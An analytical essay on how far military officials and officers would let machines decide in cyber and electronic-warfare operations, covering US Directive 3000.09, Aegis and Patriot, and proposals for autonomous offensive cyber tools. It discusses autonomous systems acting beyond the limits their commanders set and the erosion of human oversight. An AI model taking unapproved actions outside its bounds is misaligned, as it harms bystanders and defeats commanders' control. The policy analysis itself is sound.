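# Autonomy in defensive and offensive cyber operations: where military officials would accept machine decisions

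## Kinds of cyber and electronic operations, and degrees of machine control

Cyber operations are actions that armed forces, intelligence agencies or criminals take on computers and networks to protect, spy on or damage them. Electronic warfare is the contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, including the radio waves that radar, radio and satellite navigation depend on. In both fields, events can move faster than the people in charge can respond, and armed forces already let machines make some decisions. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to choose and carry out an action without a person approving that action. Officials disagree about how much autonomy they would accept and for which tasks. Most of the public evidence on this is American.

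Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to enter a naval base's logistics network and releases a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Each copy takes a few seconds. The officer on watch needs several minutes to read the alert, understand it and telephone someone with authority to act, and by then the program may have reached every machine on the base. Defensive software could act at once. It could cut the first infected computer off from the rest, at the risk of halting a fuel delivery over a false alarm. It could trace the program's instructions to a rented server in a third country, break into that server and delete the files there. Or it could go on to disable the computers of whoever seems to be behind the intrusion. Someone must decide beforehand which of these actions the software may take alone, because nobody has time to choose while the program is spreading.

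### Whose network, and for what purpose

Joint Publication 3-12, the US armed forces' doctrine for cyberspace operations (public edition, 2018), has terms for those options. It sorts missions by whether the action stays inside a network that the military owns or has orders to protect, and by what the authority ordering the mission wants to achieve.

Cutting off the infected computer is an internal defensive measure because it takes place inside the protected network and responds to a specific threat. Searching the base's other machines for more copies of the program is also an internal defensive measure. Routine upkeep, such as installing software patches, is a separate category because administrators do it whether or not anyone is attacking.

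Breaking into the rented server is a response action. Its purpose is defensive, but it takes place outside the protected networks and without the permission of the server's owner, which may well be a hosting company that knows nothing about the intrusion. Under the doctrine, response actions can amount to a use of force and do physical damage while still counting as defensive.

An offensive cyber operation projects power by disrupting, altering or destroying systems in another party's networks. Disabling an attacker's computers could be an offensive operation or a response action, depending on the commander's purpose. It is a response action if the aim is to stop an intrusion in progress, and an offensive operation if the aim is to blind an air-defence headquarters before a raid. The two are hard to distinguish in practice partly because the code and the target can be the same.

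Permission is harder to obtain for actions further from the military's own networks. Defenders of a military network work under standing orders and do not need a new decision for every infected laptop. Response actions and offensive operations need a specific military order, coordinated with other commands and agencies, with attention to scope and to the rules of engagement (the instructions on when forces may use force). Authority for offensive operations starts with the president and the secretary of defence, who can delegate it to commanders.

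These levels of permission affect how easily a machine can be authorized to act. A standing order that lets a junior administrator isolate a computer can, with little change, let software do the same. But when each mission ordinarily needs its own order from a senior commander, there is no standing order to extend. For a machine to strike an outside server within seconds, the commander would have to approve the strike in advance, before anyone had identified the attacker or the server.

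### Electronic attack and electronic protection

Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy, for example by jamming, to degrade an opponent's radar, radio or navigation. Electronic protection keeps one's own radar, radio and navigation working under jamming, for example with a radio that hops to a clear frequency. Officials tend to mention electronic warfare alongside cyber because both act on machines and signals and affect people only indirectly, and because a jammer facing an unfamiliar radar signal has about as little time to adapt as a network defender has. The two also overlap in their equipment, since a radio link can carry malicious code into a network that has no connection to the internet.

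### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy usually describe human control in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. For example, the software flags an infected computer and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene in time.

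Human control of a network operation depends on whether a person can intervene in time. An officer may have a stop button and a screen of live alerts and still be out of the loop, if the software isolates forty computers before anyone has read the first alert. Vignard observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that automated responses to network threats were already too fast for people to observe or control as they happened. The stop button still has some value where the action can be reversed, since the officer can reconnect the forty computers in the morning, but it has much less once the software has deleted files on somebody else's server.

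A single product can also have different degrees of machine control for different functions. Detection may run with nobody watching, isolating a laptop may happen under supervision, and isolating the server that handles fuel orders may require an officer's approval. A commander who hears only that the product is "autonomous", and not for which functions, learns very little about what it will do unattended.

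The degree of control also can't be inferred from the technology alone. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly an entire mission by itself. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each engagement. The user therefore chooses to keep a person in the loop, even though the drone is capable of more autonomy.

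The degree of machine control can also change during a fight. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it engages targets by itself, when more threats arrive than a person can track. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) treats both that switch and the commander's earlier decision to authorise the gun's use as exercises of human judgment. A network defence could have a similar switch, which a commander would turn on when an attack begins and off when it ends. The commander might turn it on too late, though, because the first sign of an intrusion may be the damage, whereas a ship's crew can usually see missiles coming.

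People also disagree about whether fast, rule-bound software should be called "autonomous" at all. Vignard asks when an automated response to a cyber threat would become autonomous, and suggests that machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, will distinguish automated weapons from those that make significant decisions themselves. On that view, a fixed rule that blocks any address after fifty failed logins is only automated. But a fixed rule can halt the base's fuel orders as completely as a learned one, so in deciding what a machine may do alone, it seems more useful to ask whether a person approves the action than how the software arrives at it.

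### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exemption

US policy on autonomous weapons takes the same functional approach. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version in January 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition does not depend on whether the weapon uses machine learning. It includes weapons that an operator can override if they need no further input to attack, so a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous under this definition.

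By contrast, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense text, a specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop, but the category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can control after launch.

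The distinction applies to networks only by analogy, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its scope. Software ordered to disable one named server would be semi-autonomous, while software ordered to disable any machine that transmits the malicious program would be autonomous, because it would pick the target.

The directive excludes cyber weapons altogether, so they are exempt from its requirements on testing and human judgment as well as from its senior review. Under that review, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Certain weapons can skip the review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack, and systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, a category that can include jamming.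 These weapons, such as a ship's defensive gun, must still meet the requirements on testing and human judgment. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis that predates the 2023 version of the directive, describes cyber weapons as an example of this exemption from review rather than as outside the directive.

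Some of those requirements would be hard to meet if they applied. The Department of Defense wants developers to test autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, and to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. A weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. It would be difficult to engineer software that spreads through foreign networks but reliably stops at the intended boundary, and Directive 3000.09 does not require developers to do so.

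The exemption probably changes little for purely defensive software, because the directive also leaves out systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that disconnects computers on its owner's network is hard to describe as a weapon. The exemption matters mainly for response actions and offensive operations.

People familiar with the development of the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), told Vignard that it excluded cyber for pragmatic reasons. Addressing cyber's special issues would have delayed a policy that the department urgently needed for its emerging robotic systems. The drafters did not regard autonomous cyber systems as a different kind of thing. This account is believable, though it rests on unnamed sources. It does less to explain why the 2023 version kept the exclusion after the department had had a decade to consider it.

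Diplomats have also separated autonomous weapons from cyber operations, seemingly without meaning to. Since 2014, member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in meetings that include outside experts and campaigners, and much of the discussion has concerned "meaningful human control". A separate series of UN expert groups, which grew out of a 1998 Russian-sponsored resolution, dealt with cyber operations. Those groups had 15 to 25 member states and met behind closed doors. Vignard found in 2017 that they had not discussed meaningful human control, and that the two sets of talks had almost no participants in common.

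Cyber capabilities that fall outside the directive are still subject to the law of war and to the orders and rules of engagement for each mission. In February 2020, the secretary of defence also adopted ethical principles that cover the Department of Defense's AI capabilities generally. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. These broad commitments do not specify who must approve what, or when.

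Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior defence officials, believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, states that the phrase was intentionally left out. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by making an informed decision to use a weapon, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz does note that the United States committed, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

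Horowitz would drop the language of loops because it implies constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. The objection is fair for missiles, but disputes in network defence are often about whether a person can still halt a particular action, and the term "human judgment" is too vague to settle them. Just Security notes that the term has no agreed definition and that US diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. An official who cites Directive 3000.09 as the reason a cyber weapon must have a human in the loop is mistaken, because the directive does not require one and does not cover cyber weapons.

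On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 wording within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Gallego had some reason to worry, because in January Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

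The memorandum's instruction to update the directive does not mention cyber capabilities, but another part covers them because the White House wants every AI technology that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to having a human on the loop. The definition sets no time limit for the correction, so software that finishes its work in seconds could meet the standard if someone can repair the damage afterwards.

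## What defence officials and officers say they would accept

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, so the public learns American officials' views on machine decisions in cyberspace mainly from interviews. The fullest record is in *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive. Scharre also confirms on the record the pragmatic reason that unnamed sources gave Vignard for the cyber exemption.

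Two of the officials Scharre interviewed, Brad Tousley and Bob Work, named cyberspace and electronic warfare as fields where they would accept more autonomy. They disagreed about whether a machine should be able to strike back.

### Tousley, Work and the counterattack

Tousley ran the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds experimental military technology. He saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations and told Scharre that the "goal is not offense—it's defense".

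Work, who was two levels above Tousley as deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, would let machines choose targets in a few defensive situations where everyone approaching is hostile. He listed electronic warfare, cyberwarfare and missile defence. He compared a cyber defence that hits back to Aegis, the system that protects American warships from missiles, and gave "a cyber counter attack" as an example of a decision the machine could make.

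Neither man was asking for software that starts a conflict, but they differed over cases like the rented server in the naval base example. Work would let the defending software break into that server and delete the attacker's files, or take similar action, without waiting for an officer. Such a response action ordinarily needs a senior commander's order, so Work was willing to give software a decision that most officers cannot make.

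Tousley, though, was prepared to accept less human supervision than Work. He expected people to shift to monitoring as machines fought machines. He also found it hard to say whether the monitors should intervene at all in cyberspace and electronic warfare, where exchanges would be much faster than human reactions. Work wanted automated safeguards and a person in charge as the "ultimate circuit breaker". He accepted that a counterattack could go badly wrong, even crashing an aircraft, and said that scientists, ethicists and lawyers would have to help work out the checks. But a person can only stop a counterattack that lasts long enough to interrupt, and Work did not explain how a person could interrupt one in a fight at machine speed.

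Tousley's restraint about offence is a little odd given that his office was also developing CODE, a programme for groups of drones that would find and attack targets together even when an enemy jammed their communications. When Scharre asked whether a person would have to authorise every target, Tousley answered that it would depend on the rules of engagement, which might loosen in an intense war. He thought policymakers and commanders should decide on such permissions, while DARPA's job was to show what the technology could do. So "defence only" may describe what DARPA was trying to build in cyberspace rather than a limit Tousley thought commanders should always observe. His main worry was testing, because he doubted that engineers could test autonomous systems well enough to quantify how far to trust them.

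Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had faced a similar problem on land and was undecided. In Israel, he sat in a tank fitted with Trophy, a system that shoots down incoming rockets, while his hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade nearby and Trophy intercepted it automatically. Kendall wondered about automating return fire too. Shooting back immediately might save the crew from a second rocket but might also kill bystanders. Kendall had more say than Tousley because he was one of the three officials who had to approve a new autonomous weapon under the 2012 directive. He told Scharre that the department had not decided, and that no weapon had yet come close to triggering the review.

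### Work's limits on the first response

In a February 2016 interview for Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*, Work described how he would restrain such a machine. He was then promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the American military ahead of Russia and China by pairing people with AI. He wanted AI to help people decide in most areas, but said forces would have to rely on machines in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber because "you're going to fight those fights at machine speeds".

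Work's model was a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision. The driver has delegated that one decision and is out of the loop for a few seconds. Similarly, a commander cannot direct the machine while it is fending off an attack, but can set limits beforehand on how much it may do alone. Work called these limits the "parameters of your initial response".

Breaking Defense illustrated such a response with a radio that moves to an unjammed frequency, which is electronic protection, and a computer that erases malware, which is an internal defensive measure. Missile defence is the only example that involves firing at anything, and the interview includes no example of a counterattack on an attacker's network. Work's conversation with Scharre shows that he would go further than Tousley, although this interview alone would suggest that their positions are close.

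In the same interview, Work insisted on making sure "that the human is always in the loop". This is consistent with the rest of the interview if being in the loop means setting the limits beforehand, which is how Horowitz treats the automatic mode on the Phalanx gun, but not if it means approving each action. Many officials use the phrase in the looser sense, so a promise to keep a human in the loop is weak evidence that anyone will approve a particular action.

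The word "initial" also leaves later responses unaddressed. Suppose the defending software blocks an intruder, and the intruder's software finds another way in a second later. The defence has to respond again, but the commander has set limits only for the first response and nobody has had time to set new ones. Work would presumably want the limits to cover the whole exchange, but the longer it lasts, the harder it is to foresee what they must include.

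Both of Work's statements, and Tousley's, predate AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal through many steps and tools. The "learning machines" Work had in mind could adapt somewhat without a programmer's help, and the article's example was Google's driverless car. Limits are fairly easy to write for software that picks from a short list of responses, such as changing frequency or deleting a file. But an agent works out its own steps, so its commander would have to rule out harmful actions that nobody has thought of yet.

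### Australia and the decision-maker in the chain

Peter Anstee, who was in charge of cyber and technology security policy at Australia's Department of Home Affairs, was more cautious at a security conference in Canberra in October 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI’s role in cyber threat decision making*, he said the principle for military uses was, for the moment, always to have a decision-maker in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Home Affairs is a civilian department, so his remarks show one senior official's view rather than military doctrine.

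Asked whether a person could keep up with an attack guided by AI, Anstee said the government was still grappling with the question and had no simple answer. But he did not think cyber attack and defence were yet too fast for a human decision-maker to step in. He made a partial exception for threats to life, where the government had not defined the risks satisfactorily. When the reporter suggested that Australia might simply lack experience of that kind of fighting, Anstee replied that the thresholds remained undefined.

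Anstee's claim seems to conflict with Vignard's observation, seven years earlier, that automated responses were already too fast for people to observe. The two are compatible if Anstee meant the pace of a whole engagement. A program may copy itself in seconds, but the operation around it takes days or weeks from the first break-in to the damage, and an officer can make decisions at several points along the way. As long as engagements unfold that way, keeping a person in the chain has little disadvantage and Anstee can leave the thresholds for later, but he offered no rule for when they no longer do.

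Shiri Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University who advises Australia's foreign ministry, spoke on the same panel and doubted that having a human in the process means much unless that person can actually do the job. Someone who has to verify targets that 300 drones have generated at once is formally part of the process but has no realistic chance of checking them. Krebs had also interviewed intelligence analysts, who feared that leaving collection and analysis to AI was eroding their skills. If they are right, human checks will become less useful over time, because analysts will lose the practice they need to catch the machine's mistakes.

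The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop of lawyers and officers from two NATO countries, organised by the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Participants expected the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks to overwhelm human operators and force commanders to rely on automated defences, with little or no time to verify the effects. They saw a legal argument for accepting this. Commanders are judged by what was reasonable in the circumstances, and a fast operation leaves time for fewer precautions, so acting on a machine's output without checking it may sometimes be lawful.

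The participants also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. An outside observer can't tell whether an officer had no time to check the output or had time and didn't bother. The participants added that even a careful commander may be unable to find out whether relying on the system is reasonable, because the available ways of testing AI give limited assurance. Tousley had raised the same concern about ten years earlier.

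Anstee's factual premise has become harder to defend since 2024. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, called AI an "unprecedented" threat. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, as hackers used AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). More attacks leave the same number of people less time for each one. For the officer on watch, this has much the same effect as faster attacks, though it doesn't prove that any single attack is too fast for a person.

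Australian advice has nonetheless stayed near Anstee's position. In guidance from 27 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes human oversight as essential and warns that automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new routes for attackers. Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* reports that the directorate wants AI agents to have clear operational limits, strong human oversight and sandboxing (confinement to a closed environment). The guidance is addressed to security chiefs defending their own organisations' networks and does not cover what an Australian commander may do to other networks.

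### British policy and a case for going on the offensive

British policy allows machines more autonomy, at least for defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for rigorous human control over AI systems but accepts that this does not always require "some form of real-time human supervision". For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context appropriate human involvement". This phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Within three months, a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) asked the ministry how it would turn the phrase into guidance for officers. The ministry was still following the same approach when it published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

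A serving British official argues for going further in a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026). The official, who signs as DW, works for the National Cyber Force, which Britain set up in 2020 to carry out offensive cyber operations with staff from the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service. DW writes in a personal capacity, and the force funded the volume. DW points out that the ministry relaxes real-time supervision for defence, and argues that Britain should reconsider limiting this to defence.

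Since 2023 the National Cyber Force has publicly committed itself to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. DW would replace "precise" with "proportionate" because planners can spend months preparing to enter one system through one flaw, only for the owner to fix it within hours. They must then begin again with a new target, new tools and new costs. DW would have planners set the bounds of what is proportionate and then let autonomous tools adapt or attack again within them. The tools could switch quickly from the planned target to others that appear briefly. Such a tool would count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if the directive covered cyber.

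The proposal depends heavily on software being able to recognise whether an attack on a target would be proportionate. In the law of armed conflict, proportionality means weighing the harm an attack may be expected to do to civilians against the military advantage. DW stresses that planners would still consider those factors. But planners can only weigh the targets they know about, and the reason for using autonomous tools is to reach targets that turn up later. The software would apply the planners' limits to a system that none of them had examined. Someone would need to have foreseen, for example, that the target might be a telephone exchange that also routes emergency calls.

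DW reaches the proposal through three imagined versions of 2035. In one, technology companies link people's brains to computers. In another, China leads a world of closely surveilled "smart cities". In the third, a sceptical public slows AI down. In all three, decisions are faster and leaders depend more on what computers show them. The scenarios are a reasonable way to ask whether today's principles will last, but they cannot show that autonomous attack tools would work. DW assumes that Britain will keep the technical ability to attack new systems, and sets aside improvements in defence, to concentrate on policy.

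Others in the same volume are less keen. Andrew Dwyer, a British academic, warns in its conclusion that growing automation makes poorly accountable, imprecise and badly calibrated operations more likely, and could strain Britain's standing as a responsible actor. Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, concedes that states with few constraints have more options, but thinks democracies must commit to responsible behaviour if the public is to let them run these operations at all. Neither rejects autonomy in offence outright, and Dwyer objects to automating without careful management.

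In a US master's thesis, *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, Wettstein (2025) argued that offensive cyber operations have considerable room for more autonomy because their lethality is low. Wettstein examined how armed forces had adopted loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and escort jammers, and found that the more autonomous and lethal a weapon was, the harder it was to adopt. Wettstein then rated two pieces of malware low for lethality and low to medium for autonomy: Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Conficker, which infected millions of computers from 2008.

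Lethality is a poor measure of harm here, however. Conficker caused no known deaths, but it spread to an estimated 8 to 15 million machines, and an industry consortium needed a major effort to contain it. The thesis's argument about control is stronger. Wettstein built three interfaces for the same kind of cyber system in a simulated network, one with a person in the loop, one with a person on the loop and one with a person out of the loop. This suggests that a force need not fix the degree of human control when it buys an autonomous tool.

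Comparable public statements from NATO, Japanese, Israeli and Chinese officials are hard to find. China has said more about the law than about autonomy, but its legal position matters for any machine that acts abroad. According to DW, the Chinese foreign ministry holds that infringing on China's cyber infrastructure violates its sovereignty and is a wrongful act under international law. France, a British ally, also applies sovereignty to cyberspace, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule there. If British software broke into a rented server in France to delete an attacker's files, Britain might regard the action as lawful and France might not, and software that acted within seconds would leave no time to consult the French government first.

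### What officers think

Senior officials set policy, but the officers below them will have to decide whether to switch a system on. The closest thing to a measurement of those officers' views in this field is a Finnish survey, published in 2026 as *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, and 134 officers responded, 69% of those invited. The respondents came from every branch of the armed forces and from the Border Guard, and officers at this level have typically served for ten to fifteen years.

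The officers rated six statements on a five-point scale, from full disagreement to full agreement, and about 68% of them added comments. The questions assumed that there were no legal obstacles and that other NATO members had approved something similar. These assumptions removed two common reasons to hesitate, so the officers would probably be less permissive in practice than their answers suggest.

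None of the statements covered whether a machine should take a cyber action by itself, defensive or offensive. The closest statement was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers objected that decisions about life, lethal force or legal liability must stay with a person. Some made an exception for orders that have practically no alternative, since an AI could issue those just as well, and a few would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Allowing orders to autonomous systems would cover a great deal in a network, because defensive software gives orders almost entirely to other machines.

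Another statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Several officers said this would deliberately weaken their own side and preferred to set limits case by case, according to how reliable and secure a system was. Turunen and Keinonen report that the answers changed significantly in autumn 2025, when most favoured using AI as widely as possible. The officers argued that limits would only give an advantage to an adversary who did not share them. Part of the change may be due to a different group of students answering, but it also fits the period, when AI was improving quickly and Russia, Finland's neighbour, was fighting a long war in Ukraine.

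The officers also considered whether to refrain from cyber operations whose consequences are not precisely known. Many answered that consequences are never certain in war, with artillery or anything else, and that the usual target identification and collateral damage estimates were enough. Some saw cyber as a milder means to try before physical force, but still wanted an analysis of the effects on bystanders and infrastructure. Officers would take risks without full information when defending the state's existence, but would be more careful in offence.

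The officers were distinguishing between kinds of war, whereas military doctrine distinguishes between defensive and offensive cyber operations, so their remark doesn't show support for limiting autonomy to defence. A Finnish commander fighting off an invasion might well order an offensive cyber operation against the invader's railways, knowing little about the consequences, and regard it as existential defence. The remark is also about how much risk a commander should accept, not whether a machine may accept it on the commander's behalf.

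Turunen and Keinonen found strong support for using AI in demanding military tasks as long as people stay involved, which they describe as having a human on the loop. In many of the comments they report, officers wanted more human control than that, such as people always having the last word, which amounts to a human in the loop. The officers also wanted to understand how an AI system reaches its output, and many would trust its picture of the battlefield only after testing had shown it to be reliable. Turunen and Keinonen end with military necessity, concluding that a small nation cannot insist on moral superiority if doing so gives the adversary a significant advantage.

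Two surveys in other countries had similar results, though they are not closely comparable. Peter Lushenko studied trust in AI-enhanced military technology in 2023 among people serving at the American military colleges in Carlisle and Newport, and researchers at the University of New South Wales asked Australian cadets in 2019 about working with autonomous weapons. In Turunen and Keinonen's comparison, respondents in all three countries wanted people involved in decisions and trusted the systems more when they understood them. American officers, like the Finns, gave their adversaries' use of AI as a main reason for developing it. As Turunen and Keinonen describe them, neither survey dealt with cyber operations in particular. It would be more useful to ask the same officers whether the same software may isolate a computer, break into an attacker's server or disable an enemy's network.

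### From the most cautious position to the most permissive

The officials' positions can be ordered by the kinds of action they would hand to a machine. The order is rough because the statements span ten years and only the British one is official policy.

Anstee would delegate the least to machines. His principle concerns the kill chain, and he did not say whether it extends to everyday network defence, where software has for years blocked suspicious traffic without human approval. If it does, ordinary firewalls violate it; otherwise, he may agree with Tousley about most of what happens inside a military's own networks.

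British policy and Tousley would both let machines act without close supervision in defence, but neither makes clear where defence stops. American doctrine counts response actions as defensive, so a rule of "defence only" does not by itself keep a machine inside its own network. Scharre, who had heard both Tousley and Work out, thought they disagreed, so Tousley probably did mean to exclude the counterattack, but his published words are too brief to be sure.

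Work would allow the counterattack, but he did not say how sure the machine must be about who is attacking. His condition that everyone approaching is hostile fits a missile heading for a warship fairly well, but a computer sending malicious traffic may belong to a hospital that the attacker has broken into. The software would need some way to tell the attacker's own computer from a hijacked one before it struck.

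DW would accept the most autonomy and is the only one of these officials to ask for machine decisions in offensive operations. The chapter leaves open whether an operator would have to approve each new target. Waiting for approval would slow the tool down just when a target was about to disappear, so DW presumably has in mind an operator who watches the tool work or reads about its actions afterwards.

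## The argument for limiting autonomy to defence

Tousley's published remarks do not explain why machine decisions should stop at defence, but other officials and researchers have given reasons that fit together into an argument. It has six premises:

- The attacker sets the pace, so a defender who waits for approval may be too late.
- The defender acts only on systems it owns.
- Whatever is attacking has shown by its conduct that it is hostile.
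- People can undo most wrong actions afterwards.
- The defender need not know who is responsible for the attack, so attribution can wait.
- People have set the limits of the machine's action beforehand.

If all six conditions hold, the machine takes over only decisions that nobody had time to make, and its mistakes do little lasting harm. Most of these conditions fail for a typical offensive operation, because the commander usually chooses when to begin, acts on someone else's systems, and has to know whose they are.

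### How well the premises hold

A commander planning an attack can often spare an hour for approval, while the defender has to respond whenever the attack comes. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts the freedom to choose when to strike among the attacker's advantages. An attacker can wait for a newly published software flaw, or for a cold week when a power cut would do the most harm. Caton, in *Complexity and Emergence*, gives about 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice danger in an opponent's move. Processors work in billionths of a second, and an officer has to do much more than notice danger. The Australian Department of Defence's procedures aimed to resolve network problems in hours, if not days, when Dowse (2018) described them in *The Need for Trusted Autonomy in Military Cyber Security*.

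Defenders can slow an attack down, though. Lohn points out that they can make a computer wait for a person's approval before it encrypts a disk, transfers a very large file or deletes the records it needs to start up. These pauses reduce productivity somewhat, but they give a person time to decide.

Ownership matters mainly because of what the owner knows and controls. Defenders configure their own networks, can monitor almost anything on them, and should know which machines do essential work, such as handling fuel orders. In practice, they often know less than they should. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's offensive cyber team, who said that the team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. Militaries also depend on networks they don't own. According to Dowse, much of the Australian department's information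 was on networks outside its control, including those of its contractors.

Inside a protected network, a defender can judge a program by what it does, although some behaviour is ambiguous. An administrator making an urgent backup, for example, can look much like a thief copying files. But software that is encrypting every file on a naval base is a problem whether a foreign intelligence service wrote it or an administrator installed a faulty update, and isolating the affected computers helps in both cases. Dowse argued that defenders should respond first rather than dwell on whether the cause is an attack or a fault. The defender needs to know who is responsible only when the response goes beyond the network and targets the attacker.

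The premise that mistakes can be undone is the weakest, because it holds for only some defensive actions. Reconnecting a laptop takes minutes, but Lohn lists killing a running program, wiping a device and suspending a service as actions that could be risky to delegate. Setting limits beforehand is easier. People can prepare settings for each level of alert, and a computer can apply them just as fast on a person's command as on its own. AI could adapt to an unexpected attack better than a fixed plan could, but an attacker might trick it into doing more harm than good.

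Dowse suggested that the ultimate goal might be to take people out of the loop in defensive cyber operations, but did not suggest this for offensive ones. Dowse thought in 2018 that the necessary trust was not yet achievable. Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) describes a later programme, funded by the British defence ministry's science laboratory, that aspires to "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms.

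### The comparison with Aegis

Work compared a cyber defence that hits back to Aegis, which American warships have carried since 1983. Aegis links a ship's radar to its weapons and follows rules that the crew writes. *Army of None* describes four settings. In Manual, sailors carry out the whole engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything fires. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at any threat that fits the rules, but the crew can stop it. A captain can combine settings, for example by using Auto-Special against cruise missiles while requiring approval for shots at aircraft.

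The ship's officers and senior sailors start writing the rules months before a deployment. The captain approves them, and only the captain can activate them or authorize the officer on watch, in writing, to do so. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew runs the rules against real radar traffic with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything there would make Aegis fire in peacetime. A key-operated switch cuts the electrical power that a launch needs, so no software error can fire a missile during the test.

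At the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, Scharre watched a crew shoot at simulated targets. A manual shot took well under a minute, and a shot in Auto-Special mode took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer turned a key to allow the shot and turned it back immediately afterwards. In a final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight.

The manual shot was already quick, so speed is only part of the reason for automation. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, said manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people who are also directing fighters and fighting off small boats can miss a missile. Work likewise told Breaking Defense that a crew facing a heavy raid would let the machine decide which threats to shoot at and how many missiles to use. Network defenders face a similar problem when hundreds of alerts arrive at once.

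Human approval is not always safer under such pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats when it mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on its normal route and transmitting its identity. *Army of None* argues that an Aegis system following well-written rules should not have fired at it.

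An automatic mode designed for one setting can be dangerous in another, as with the Patriot air-defence system. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its designers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit there, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's eleven ballistic missile engagements were attacks on its own side, shooting down a British Tornado and an American F-18.

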